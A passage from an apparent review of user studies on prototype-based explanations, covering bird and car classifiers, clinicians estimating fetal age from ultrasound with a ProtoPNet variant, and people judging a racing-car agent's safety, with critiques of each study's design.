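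In one experiment, people judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of the animal or car and nothing else. In the second, they judged whether the prototype and the matching region of a new photograph showed the same thing. In the third, they guessed which class the model had chosen.

| Model | Acceptable prototypes | Matches that people found similar | Model outputs that people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
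| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People approved of nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches, so the galleries of good-looking prototypes that papers on these models usually show are poor evidence that the matches will make sense.

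People guessed ProtoPNet's output almost perfectly (last column), even though they rejected most of its matches. The display made this possible by listing, for each photograph, the ten prototypes with the highest scores, each with a number for its class and a percentage for its relative score. If seven of the ten carry the number 14, including the top three, a participant can answer "14" without looking at the pictures. People did much worse with ProtoPool, probably because its prototypes belong to several classes, so each came with three numbers. The experiment shows that people can follow the final step, where the model adds up the scores. To find out whether the pictures contribute anything, Davoodi and colleagues would have to show another group the same numbers without the pictures.

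They also used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. For ProtoPool, the top ten are enough for only 12% of the bird photographs, and the top 100 of its 202 prototypes are enough for only 39%. A short list of prototypes therefore doesn't account for ProtoPool's decisions on most bird photographs, and the 48.8% comes from the photographs that are easiest to explain with a few prototypes.

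How prototypes are presented affects how often people answer correctly. In a user study of ProtoConcepts, which shows several pictures for each prototype, Ma and colleagues found that people answered correctly 62.1% of the time. People who saw ProtoPNet's single pictures were correct 51.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. LucidPPN's separate scores for colour brought a similar improvement over PIP-Net. Even with these gains, people choosing between two answers still get about a third wrong.

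HIVE and the study by Davoodi and colleagues cover models from 2022 or earlier. Newer models may match patches in ways that people find more sensible, but few researchers have checked. Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers, of which 45 propose methods and only three are analyses. They still describe the similarity gap as unresolved.

### Clinicians and the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested prototype explanations on users who knew the subject and had a decision to make, a situation that bird studies can't cover. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated how many weeks pregnant a woman was from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head.

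The model is a version of ProtoPNet that sorts images into 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Fetuses of similar ages look alike, so a prototype may count towards several ranges. Nicolson and colleagues also removed small weights, so that the four prototypes shown on the screen accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%. The explanation amounts to "this fetus is about 30 weeks old because this region looks like that one, from a 30-week fetus".

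Each clinician assessed 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and the explanation.

| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

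The estimate helped a great deal, but the explanation's further improvement of 1.4 days was not significant. Six clinicians improved with the explanation, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval from these ten changes runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit or a small harm.

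Everyone also saw the explanations last, on their third attempt at the task, so practice could account for some of the 1.4 days and for the slight rise in confidence. A group that received only the estimate in both the second and third stages would have shown how much people improve without any explanation.

Nicolson and colleagues expected the explanations to increase trust, but they did not. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, though this could be chance. One participant wrote that the highlighted boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", a complaint lay people also had about the bird explanations. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head and comparing it with a growth chart, so an explanation based on what a patch looks like doesn't fit the way they work.

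To study reliance, Nicolson and colleagues compared each clinician's first, unaided estimate with the model's. They counted moving towards the model's estimate as appropriate if it was closer to the truth, and staying put or moving away as appropriate if it was further off. Suppose a sonographer first estimates 140 days, the model predicts 160 and the true age is 158. Changing the estimate to 153 would be appropriate. If the true age were 138, the same change would be over-reliance.

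The clinicians behaved appropriately 65.8% of the time with the estimate alone and 69.2% of the time when they also saw the explanation, again not a significant difference. With explanations, they ignored good advice about twice as often as they followed bad advice, partly because little of the model's advice was bad. Its average error was 9.4 days, low enough that a clinician who copied its estimates would have beaten the group's average in every stage.

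This also suggests how the explanations could help one person and hurt another. The clinician who moved closest to the model went from 49% agreement to 98% and improved by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% to 69%, got worse by 4.4 days and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The explanations may have affected these two mainly by making the model more or less persuasive. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

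A better test of whether people refuse bad advice would include enough wrong recommendations to count separately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review that covers explanations of all kinds, describes one clinician study that varied whether the advice was correct. The review reports that explanations improved overall performance in that study, but also lists it among three studies that found over-reliance on the AI or a related bias. These two findings are compatible, as they were with the mushrooms.

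### People watching a driving agent

With an agent, it usually matters most whether people can predict when it will fail. Kenny and colleagues report that people who used PW-Net had better-calibrated trust and performed better at their task than people who used standard explanation methods or a black-box agent. Trust is well calibrated if people rely on the agent where it does well and not where it does badly. Vamshi and Yang say the result shows that hand-picked prototypes let people predict both successes and failures.

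The most valuable comparison is with other explanations, because almost any information about an agent could give people an advantage over those who have none. The result shows how useful prototypes are, but it doesn't settle whether their names are accurate. If a "left bend" score tracks only how hard the agent steers left, a viewer could still predict most of the car's movements from it, because on an ordinary track the car steers left mostly in left bends.

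Vamshi and Yang tested their automatically chosen prototypes for Car Racing in a study with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes as a general explanation of the agent. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to complete the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 scenes.

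The car handled all ten scenes from the normal track but failed in all ten from a modified version of the game, which had new types of road and red obstacles. The groups with and without prototypes gave similar ratings to the familiar scenes. In the unfamiliar scenes, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the prototype group's ratings were closer to what happened.

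This is the most encouraging result for automatic prototypes because it concerns failures, not just whether the pictures look right. However, Vamshi and Yang plot the ratings without reporting averages or a significance test, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Each group gave 500 ratings, but these came from only 25 people, so one unusually cautious person would account for 20 of them. A proper test would need to account for differences between people and between scenes.

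### Insight or wariness

Participants could also have rated the failures as unsafe without understanding the agent any better. Every unfamiliar scene in this study was a failure and every familiar one was safe, so someone who distrusted anything unusual would have got all 20 right.

The table shows how the prototype group's ratings should compare with the other group's under three possible effects of seeing the prototypes.

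| Scene | More wary of everything | More wary of unfamiliar scenes | Better understanding of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, car drives safely | Lower | Same | Same or higher |
| Familiar, car fails | Lower | Same | Lower |
| Unfamiliar, car drives safely | Lower | Lower | Same or higher |
| Unfamiliar, car fails | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The ratings of familiar scenes already partly control for general wariness. If prototypes had made people more wary of everything, the group that saw them would also have rated the normal track lower, and it didn't. This is evidence against a large general effect, but a study with 25 people per group could easily miss a small one, and people may have been too sure about the normal track for a little extra caution to change their ratings.

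The study can't distinguish better understanding from wariness of unfamiliar scenes, because it tests only the cases in the top and bottom rows of the table. A study that included the middle rows could distinguish them. It would need some unfamiliar scenes that the car handles well, perhaps a road of a different colour with the same bends, and some familiar scenes where it fails. If the prototype group also rated the harmless new road as unsafe, the prototypes would have taught people only to distrust unfamiliar scenes.

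People can still learn something useful from the prototypes. The prototypes show ordinary stretches of track, so a person who then sees a red obstacle can tell that nothing like it was among the examples. But this requires no knowledge of how the agent works. A few arbitrary frames from the normal track, or a sentence saying that the car has only ever driven on empty grey roads, might work equally well, and the group without prototypes received neither.

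Comparing prototypes with no explanation can't show whether the way they were selected matters, or whether they are preferable to other kinds of explanation. To test the selection, a stronger study would add a group that sees as many randomly chosen frames from the agent's training track as there are prototypes. It could also add a group that sees a different kind of explanation, such as heat maps, and a group that reads a description of the track.

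Studies of other kinds of explanation have used controls like these. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines whether people can tell if their feedback has improved an agent. It compares ways of choosing side-by-side demonstrations, including the same situation for both versions, random situations, and situations chosen to show the difference. Situations chosen to show the difference helped people judge the change most accurately. The Rundown reports that CW-Net's designers compared its concepts with information about speed and steering. Among the prototype studies, the four-person MMD-critic pilot did include randomly chosen images.

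The choice of measure matters too. In their Pong experiment on critical states, Huang and colleagues told the comparison group that the agent won 95% of its games, which is more useful than being told there is no explanation. They asked people how much they trusted the agent and recorded in which states people took control from it and whether they were right to. Someone who takes over constantly scores badly on the takeover measure, but being overly cautious doesn't lower a person's score when they rate the safety of a scene that always ends in a crash.

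### Why birds and driving may give different results

Prototypes seem to have helped people more in studies of racing cars than in studies of birds or ultrasound images. But the studies differ in many other ways, so the difference may have little to do with whether the prototypes explained an agent or a classifier.

Part of the difference comes from the pictures. Most adults know what a left bend looks like and what a car should do there, but few can say whether two patches of brown feathers match in the details that distinguish one sparrow species from another. The racing car also has only a few prototypes, which people can learn quickly. In HIVE, every ProtoPNet prediction came with ten prototypes, and participants took about twice as long on the ProtoPNet studies as on the GradCAM studies.

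Expertise could make prototype explanations more or less helpful. An ornithologist might see at once that a match makes no sense, while a lay person might assume there is a good reason for it. The sonographers did notice strange matches, but this didn't reliably improve their estimates, because the model was usually right anyway. An expert who rejects a good estimate because of a bad explanation is worse off than a novice who never looked at the explanation. No study of prototypes has yet compared lay people with experts, so the effect of expertise is still unknown.

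Whether prototypes help people notice a model's errors probably depends most on the kind of error. The racing car failed in scenes with red obstacles or strange roads, and people can quickly see that the prototypes include neither. When a bird classifier confuses two species, however, the photograph usually resembles the prototypes of the wrong species, and the explanation shows the closest matches. In HIVE, people believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong answers.

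A driving agent can also make that kind of mistake. It might enter an ordinary left bend slightly too fast and slide off the road. The nearest prototype would be an ordinary left bend with a high similarity score, so a viewer would reasonably feel reassured. Vamshi and Yang's study contains no such scene. If it did, people shown prototypes could well do worse on that scene than people shown no explanation.
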